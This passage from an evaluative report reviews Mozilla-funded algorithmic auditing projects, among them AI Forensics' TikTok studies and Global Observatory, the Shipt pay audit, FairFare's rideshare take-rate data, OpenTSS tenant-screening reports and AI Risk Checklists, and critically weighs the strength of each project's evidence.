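The evidence for the block is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The headline figure, the team's estimate that 95% of content had disappeared, is based on where TikTok's users were. About 5% were in Russia, so Romano and colleagues assumed that the other 95% of content came from abroad. That holds only if people everywhere post at the same rate, and it doesn't show how much of what Russians actually watched was gone.

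Some accounts in Russia could still upload through a loophole. One posted eight pro-war videos after the restrictions and received more than six million views. In a second report in April, the team found that most content about the war on TikTok in Russia had opposed it before the ban, but afterwards only pro-Kremlin content got through. Marc Faddoul, who co-directed the group, described these results in Mozilla's *One Year of Holding TikTok Accountable*.

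For the third report, in August 2022, a simulated user with an account visited the profile of the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which showed no recent videos, and then followed it. A Sputnik video from May promptly appeared in the account's For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations. The team called this "shadow-promotion" (Tracking Exposed's *Shadow-promotion* (2022)). The term is a little strong, because the videos appeared only after the account followed their source. The test shows that TikTok was not enforcing its ban consistently, but not that it was recommending these videos to people who had shown no interest in them.

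### Why Mozilla funded the group twice

The Russian work had visible effects. TikTok acknowledged the ban on foreign content only after the first report, when journalists asked about it. Six US senators also wrote to its chief executive about the findings. In *Impact Story* (Jayasuriya, 2024), Mozilla calls the first $50,000 a "risky bet" and credits the team with changing TikTok's behaviour. This is the view of the funder and the grantee, though TikTok's late admission supports part of it.

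Mozilla has not published its reasons for choosing the group again, but the 2023 project was meant to fix an obvious weakness of the first, particularly for researchers in the Global South. Although the tools were already free software, their code was hard to work with and had few tests and little documentation. The team also planned training workshops and an interface showing trending videos around the world.

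The existing toolkit included browser extensions that record what TikTok and YouTube show, and a program that automates a browser to repeat the same visits. In August 2023, well into the grant year, Tracking Exposed announced in its public code repository that some of the code dated from 2016 and was "becoming cumbersome to maintain", and that it was restructuring the whole project. Nothing suggests that the group resumed work on that version.

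AI Forensics put its effort into a newer system instead. Its *Annual Report 2023* describes more reliable control of simulated accounts, support for mobile devices and better documentation to help others reuse the tools. Mobile support matters because platforms often behave differently in their apps. Platforms also detect and block simulated accounts, and Faddoul told Mozilla that researchers constantly have to work around this. AI Forensics' policy is to release all its code as free software, but it is unclear whether it ever released the new system in a form that outsiders could run.

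AI Forensics and the German group AlgorithmWatch used the new system's automated browsers to ask Microsoft's chatbot Copilot questions about elections from several places in Switzerland and Germany. A third of the answers contained factual errors. During the grant year, AI Forensics also worked with its fellow grantee CheckFirst on a study of about 60,000 books recommended in Amazon's French and Belgian bookshops.

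### The TikTok Global Observatory

The clearest public product of 2023 is the TikTok Global Observatory, a world map of the videos TikTok shows to people who have not logged in. Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Mapping Platform-Mediated Proximities With the TikTok Global Observatory*. Four times a day, a program requests TikTok's For You page through home internet addresses in 197 countries and territories. It does not scroll or click, and it saves the details of the videos TikTok has preloaded, usually about eight. This adds up to about 5,000 videos a day. Collection began in December 2022, just before the grant year, so the 2023 grant can't have paid for all of it.

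The data lets researchers measure how much TikTok's recommendations overlap between two countries. They divide the number of videos recommended in both countries by the number recommended in one of them. If TikTok recommends 1,000 videos in Belgium and recommends 300 of them in France too, Belgium's score with France is 0.3. *The World According to TikTok* (Kerby, Schueler and colleagues, 2023) reports early results from August and September 2023, in which EU countries formed a tight group, while the United States, Russia and Senegal shared little with any other country. The researchers suspected that privacy law explained the EU group and that censorship explained the other three countries' low overlap, but the scores cannot confirm either explanation.

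Romano and colleagues accept that most people do not use TikTok this way. They compare the first videos, which probably have wide appeal and include little borderline material, to a showroom. The Observatory is therefore a poor tool for finding harmful recommendations, but a reasonable one for comparing countries, because personal histories do not obscure the differences.

Public access is limited. The map shows only videos from accounts with more than 500,000 followers, and researchers must apply for the full dataset.

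### Did outsiders use the tools?

Agosti reports that between 2019 and the 2023 grant, the group trained about 250 researchers, who went on to produce at least 20 articles and 11 academic papers. An EU-funded project set out to combine the group's TikTok software with Junkipedia, another monitoring tool, to compare TikTok's website with its app (NGI's *The TikTok Observatory*).

There is little evidence of outside use after the grant. Amnesty International led a 2023 study of TikTok and young people's mental health, but AI Forensics was a partner in it, as it was in the Copilot and Amazon studies. These studies show that other organisations wanted the team's help, but the grant was meant to let them work without it.

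### A later audit of AI-generated videos

AI Forensics has since moved towards studying AI-generated content. Its study *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 TikTok accounts in 20 languages for a month. These accounts post almost exclusively AI-made videos, largely automatically, and more than 65% of them were created in early 2025. They had published over 43,000 posts with 4.5 billion views, or roughly 105,000 views per post. TikTok had labelled less than 1.38% of the content as AI-generated, and 55% of the AI content had no label from either TikTok or the creator.

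The researchers deliberately selected accounts of this type, so the figures do not describe TikTok as a whole. There is no sign that the study used the code Mozilla paid for. It examined what known accounts had posted, which doesn't require a simulated user, and part of the labelling was manual. The data and analysis code are available only on request (AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts*), which seems inconsistent with the group's free-software policy. A related report, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), credits four core funders, but not Mozilla.

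The organisation is active, and its website listed a team of 15 in May 2026. Romano and colleagues described the Global Observatory in February 2026 as updated daily, so that tool counts as maintained, but the old TikTok and YouTube toolkit does not.

### Researchers' rights to data in the EU

In 2023, Twitter and Reddit restricted access, and researchers also faced major new limits on CrowdTangle, which they used to monitor Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, was supposed to expand researchers' access. Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data, and Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers apply for data that is not public.

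The first of these gives scrapers a legal argument they previously lacked. TikTok's terms forbid scraping, but Romano and colleagues argue that their data collection supports the enforcement of Article 40(12). A platform could still contest their reading of the law.

The official routes to platform data remain poor substitutes for simulated users. TikTok's research API has persistent errors in its engagement figures and leaves out some public videos. In TikTok's secure environment for sensitive data, researchers must submit their scripts for review and receive only aggregate results, often after long delays. Neither route lets them study what TikTok recommends in different places, which is mainly what simulated users record. Responses to applications under Article 40(4) have been slow too. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*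 reports that requests from January 2026 had received no response by the time of writing.

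## Tools built on reports from workers, renters and the press: Gigbox, Countering Tenant Screening and AI Risk Checklists

Auditors can use a simulated user to search YouTube from Liège, but not to drive for Uber or apply for a flat. Pay algorithms and tenant-screening software make decisions about particular people, and outsiders rarely see those decisions unless those people share them. One driver's pay statement cannot show whether low pay is due to the algorithm or a bad week. Auditors therefore rely on data donation, in which they pool pay statements, screening reports and other records that many people have shared.

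Gigbox was meant to do this for people who work through apps such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. Mozilla Foundation's *Gigbox* describes workers pooling data to compare their pay and hours with others'. Suppose a rider pays $20 for a trip and the driver gets $12. The platform keeps $8, so its share of the fare, or "take rate", is 8 / 20 = 40%. With thousands of such records, auditors can check whether the share changes over time or rises when demand is high.

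### The Shipt pay audit

Dana Calacci, one of the researchers behind Gigbox, had already used donated records to audit a pay algorithm. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) examined Shipt, a US grocery delivery company owned by Target. Shipt used to pay workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it moved them to a new formula, which it described as fairer but did not publish. Many workers thought their pay had fallen.

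Organisers first collected screenshots of workers' pay histories and typed the numbers into a spreadsheet. Calacci and Pentland replaced this with a text-message service that read the screenshots automatically and told workers how the change had affected them. Because the old formula was public, the researchers could calculate what Shipt would have paid for each order before the change. For one order worth $187.55, the old formula gives $5 + 7.5% × $187.55 = $19.07, but Shipt paid the worker $14.00, which is $5.07 less.

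After removing doubtful records, the researchers had 5,271 orders from 140 workers, including 3,119 orders paid under the new formula. The average worker gained $0.57 per order. But 41% of workers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose out week after week.

The comparison is strong because it measures each payment against the old rate for the same order, so differences between workers or seasons cannot explain the result. The sample is weaker because organisers recruited volunteers during a campaign about the pay change, and people who suspected a cut had more reason to take part. The 140 workers were a tiny part of a workforce of about 200,000. The data shows that Shipt cut some workers' pay, but the share across the company could be well above or below 41%.

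The software also made errors reading the screenshots, sometimes dropping a digit and turning a $16 payment into $6. Calacci and Pentland removed records whose totals did not add up, but any remaining error of this kind would look like a pay cut under the new formula. Their estimate that 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips is rougher still, because they counted all the time between a worker's first and last delivery of the day as working time, including any breaks.

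### From Gigbox to FairFare

Different pages give different end points for Gigbox. Calacci's *Gigbox*, an MIT Media Lab project page, describes a collection of tools for pooling workers' data while protecting their privacy. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Gigbox* (2025), a directory entry, lists the project as founded in 2020 and closed in 2022, and links to a post that seems to be about pausing the test version. Yet the same entry dates Mozilla's funding to January 2023, and Mozilla's profile of the project describes the tool as "already built".

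The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, which received the award, launched in 2022 and is now based at Princeton and Penn State universities. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) write that they had recently won a grant to support community-led audits when they approached a Colorado drivers' union in June 2023. The researchers and the union designed a new tool, FairFare, and the researchers name the 2023 Mozilla Technology Fund as a partial funder. FairFare is the only tool on the Observatory's website. So the MIT version of Gigbox had probably stopped before the award, and Mozilla's money helped pay for its successor.

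### How FairFare collects fares

The researchers first suggested that drivers put a QR code in their cars so that passengers could report what they had paid. Drivers rejected the idea because a passenger might complain, and Uber might then deactivate the driver's account.

FairFare instead uses Argyle, a company that retrieves people's work and pay records with their permission. A driver opens the FairFare website, agrees to share data and connects an Uber account through Argyle. FairFare then copies the driver's trip history, including the price each rider paid. Two team members checked the data by taking several rides, one as the driver and the other as the passenger, and the records matched what each saw in the Uber app. The team left out Lyft because Argyle's Lyft data did not include rider prices.

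For each ride, FairFare calculates:

take rate = platform fees / (rider price − tips) × 100

Subtracting the tip keeps it from making the platform's share look smaller. If the rider in the $20 example adds a $3 tip, the total becomes $23, but the take rate is still 8 / (23 − 3) = 40%.

### What 45 drivers' records showed

The Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024.

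| Rides | Number | Average price | Average base pay | Average platform fee | Average take rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76,625 | $24.71 | $13.60 | $7.44 | 30% |
| Surge | 9,756 | $30.64 | $13.80 | $10.38 | 31% |
| Airport | 9,461 | $58.74 | $30.12 | $17.31 | 29% |

The 30% figure is only approximate. Riders tipped $2.82 on average, and the prices in the table appear to include tips. If so, the formula gives 7.44 / (24.71 − 2.82) = 34%. The researchers may have arrived at 30% by averaging the rates of individual rides or by not subtracting tips. They also removed rides on which Uber's fee was negative, for instance because the rider had a discount, which raises the average.

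Calacci and colleagues conclude that Uber takes a larger share of airport fares and of surge fares, which it charges when demand is high. They base this on the most common take rates, which were 39% for surge rides and 27% for others. The average take rates barely differ, and the airport average is slightly below the overall one, so the evidence on airport rides is thin. Drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher on surge rides, even though riders paid almost $6 more. But the researchers left out bonuses, so drivers may have received more of the difference than that.

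The take rate varied much more over time, peaking at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 before falling to about 24% in 2024. Drivers had guessed that Uber was taking 55% and considered 21% fair, while the actual figure in the survey comparison was 33%. The audit therefore supported their complaint, although they had overestimated Uber's share.

Other estimates vary with whose records auditors have and when they collected them. More Perfect Union, a campaigning news outlet, published preliminary FairFare results in which the most common take rates were 53% for surge rides and 46% for others. NELP's *Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Predatory Take Rates*, from a US workers' rights group, cites a study that put Uber's rate at 42%. The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, describes research based on about 50,000 trips by just three drivers. Uber disputed that study and said it had kept an average of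 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between places and periods. Even a larger sample of volunteers could still be unrepresentative, because drivers who join through a union or a campaign may work different hours or routes from those who don't.

### How labour organisers used FairFare

The Colorado union wanted data because a transparency bill had failed in 2023, and some organisers thought lawmakers had trusted the platforms' numbers over drivers' stories. A new bill, SB 24-75, became law in June 2024. Since February 2025, it has required Uber and Lyft to show drivers and riders in Colorado what the rider paid and what the driver received, the two main numbers that FairFare was built to collect.

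Two union officials told the researchers that FairFare had helped them prepare for negotiations and argue for transparency. Examples of individual rides on which Uber took 80% or more were especially useful, while averages were less persuasive. When the data did not match members' beliefs, organisers looked for other support for their case. This is normal in a campaign, but it means that organisers may quote only the most favourable part of an audit.

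FairFare's effect on the law is hard to judge. The researchers interviewed only two officials, both from the partner union, where one of the researchers worked part-time as an organiser. They warn that the officials may have been reluctant to criticise them, and they could not trace any wording in the law to their data. The abstract of the paper's early version nevertheless claims that FairFare helped influence the bill's language and passage. The later journal version of *FairFare* claims only that it helped influence "state-level advocacy", which fits the evidence better.

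In Seattle, drivers whom a platform has wrongly deactivated can claim compensation if they can show their daily earnings for the previous 12 weeks. *FareShare* (2025) describes an extension of FairFare for these claims. Staff at a drivers' organisation enter the deactivation date, and the tool calculates the lost wages from the driver's trip records and produces a report. Sampling bias doesn't affect these claims, because each concerns only one driver's earnings.

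### Trust, and FairFare's present state

Donating trip data carries risks for workers because the records show where and when they worked, which could be enough to identify them. FairFare stores names separately from trip records and lets drivers delete their data, but Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that a court could order the researchers to reveal who took part. Organisers said some drivers remained wary despite repeated encouragement to join. In *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability*, Hsieh, Rao and colleagues (2024) treat trust, privacy and control of the data as unsolved problems for such projects generally.

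FairFare also depends on Argyle, which could change its service or lose access to Uber's data. The researchers planned to develop their own way of collecting records, but it is unclear whether they have done so.

The project kept growing after the grant year. In late November 2024, it had more than 500 drivers and 800,000 rides. By December 2025, it had four million rides from over 1,000 accounts, according to the Princeton news article *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025). But Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *FairFare* (2025), last changed in July 2026, has a notice that the project "has been put to rest". The entry is not very reliable, since it lists TikTok as FairFare's platform, and the Observatory has not confirmed the closure. FairFare counts as maintained as of July 2026 because it was active within the previous twelve months, but it may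 have closed since December 2025. The original Gigbox is inactive.

### How tenant-screening reports reach landlords

Landlords in the United States often buy reports on rental applicants from screening companies. *Which Information Matters* (So, 2022) explains how eviction records get into these reports. Each county's housing court publishes its own cases. Data brokers copy the records and sell them to screening companies, which combine them with criminal records and credit scores. Some companies list what they find, while others use their own formula to give the applicant a risk score.

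This process can make a harmless record look serious. A landlord may file for eviction just to make a tenant pay late rent. Wonyoung So, who created Countering Tenant Screening as a doctoral student at MIT, told the Mozilla Foundation that only 5% of eviction cases in Washington, D.C., end in an actual eviction. The other 95% can still count against the tenant, sometimes even if the tenant won. Correcting an error in a court record may not help, because nobody can easily trace every copy that brokers have sold.

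### OpenTSS and its missing results

So's website, OpenTSS, offered renters $100 for a copy of their screening report and promised not to share it with other companies or sell it to them. It also helped renters obtain their scores. Besides the reports, So wanted to collect renters' experiences, and told the Mozilla Foundation that tenant organisations and legal aid groups could help find enough people.

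The experiences matter because a screening report shows what the landlord was told about an applicant, but not the landlord's decision. With both, researchers could check whether people with dismissed eviction cases received lower scores and were then turned down for the home. They could also compare reports with court records to find errors.

OpenTSS has no known audit findings, because So does not appear to have published how many reports renters donated or what they showed. Without that information, no one can judge whether the $100 payments worked. The payments would also have attracted an unrepresentative group, since renters whom a landlord had turned down had more reason to take part and $100 means more to someone with a low income. Even a large collection of reports could not have shown how often screening companies make mistakes across the country, though a few dozen could have revealed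 specific faults.

MIT DUSP's *Examining Tenant Screening Technologies* summarises an undated comment that So and four MIT colleagues sent to two US consumer regulators. They recommended requiring screening companies to give every applicant a copy of their report, and called for a moratorium on tenant screening until there was a process for auditing it. The first change would make data donation much easier, since renters cannot donate reports they have never received.

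OpenTSS shows no clear sign of activity in 2025 or 2026, so it does not count as maintained. It is unclear whether it still accepts reports.

### So's experiment and the California survey

So has also studied tenant screening without donated reports. For the 2022 paper, published that August, before the grant, So showed simulated screening reports to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who said they were US landlords. The reports varied in content and presentation. Participants tended to reject anyone with a record and to treat an eviction filing as a completed eviction. On average, they also leaned towards trusting the report's score or risk assessment.

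The experiment is better than a collection of real reports at showing how particular information affects a decision, because So controlled what the reports contained. But the participants had no property or rent at stake, and they may not have been typical landlords.

The second study, TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), reports a survey of more than 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California about real rental applications. TechEquity carried out the survey with So and a market research firm. Almost two-thirds of the landlords had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation, and 20% had received predictions, such as whether an applicant would pay late. These results depend on landlords recognising AI, which is difficult when screening companies disclose so little about their methods.

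When the survey asked renters which company had screened them, only 3% named a screening company, while 76% named their landlord or property manager. This suggests a serious obstacle for OpenTSS, because most renters would not know where to request a report. Black and Latinx renters were much less likely than white renters to have their applications accepted, but TechEquity acknowledges the survey does not show that automated screening caused the gap.

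### AI Risk Checklists

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, drawn mainly from news stories. Anyone can submit a story, and editors group stories about the same event into one incident. The Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that runs the database, planned to base open risk checklists on these incidents.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a screening company confused a renter with a convicted criminal of the same name. The general risk is that the system matches records to the wrong person. An auditor of any background-check system could then ask which details must match before the software links a record to someone, and test it on people with common names. The incident would stay attached to the question as evidence that the risk is real.

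Companies that sell risk assessments often keep their checklists confidential, so clients cannot easily tell whether an assessor overlooked a known problem, and other auditors cannot reuse the work. If a checklist is open, outsiders can point out gaps, and small organisations do not have to write their own from scratch.

Press coverage is a reasonable source for such a list but a poor source of statistics. Reporters favour harms that are dramatic, easy to explain or connected to a famous company. A renter who loses a flat because of a wrong record may never learn the reason and will rarely make the news, so a risk with no recorded incidents may still be common.

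Auditors can also learn little about how dangerous a system is from its number of incidents unless they know how much it is used. If the press reports 30 harmful errors by a system that makes ten million decisions a year and three by a system that makes 10,000, the first has ten times as many incidents, but its reported error rate is 3 per million decisions, compared with 300 per million for the second. This matters less for a checklist than for a ranking, because one well-documented case is enough to justify adding a question to a checklist.

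It is unclear whether the Collaborative ever released a finished checklist tool, or whether anyone can use one in 2026, so AI Risk Checklists does not count as maintained. New entries in the AI Incident Database would not show that the checklists are maintained, because the database existed before the grant and can continue without them.
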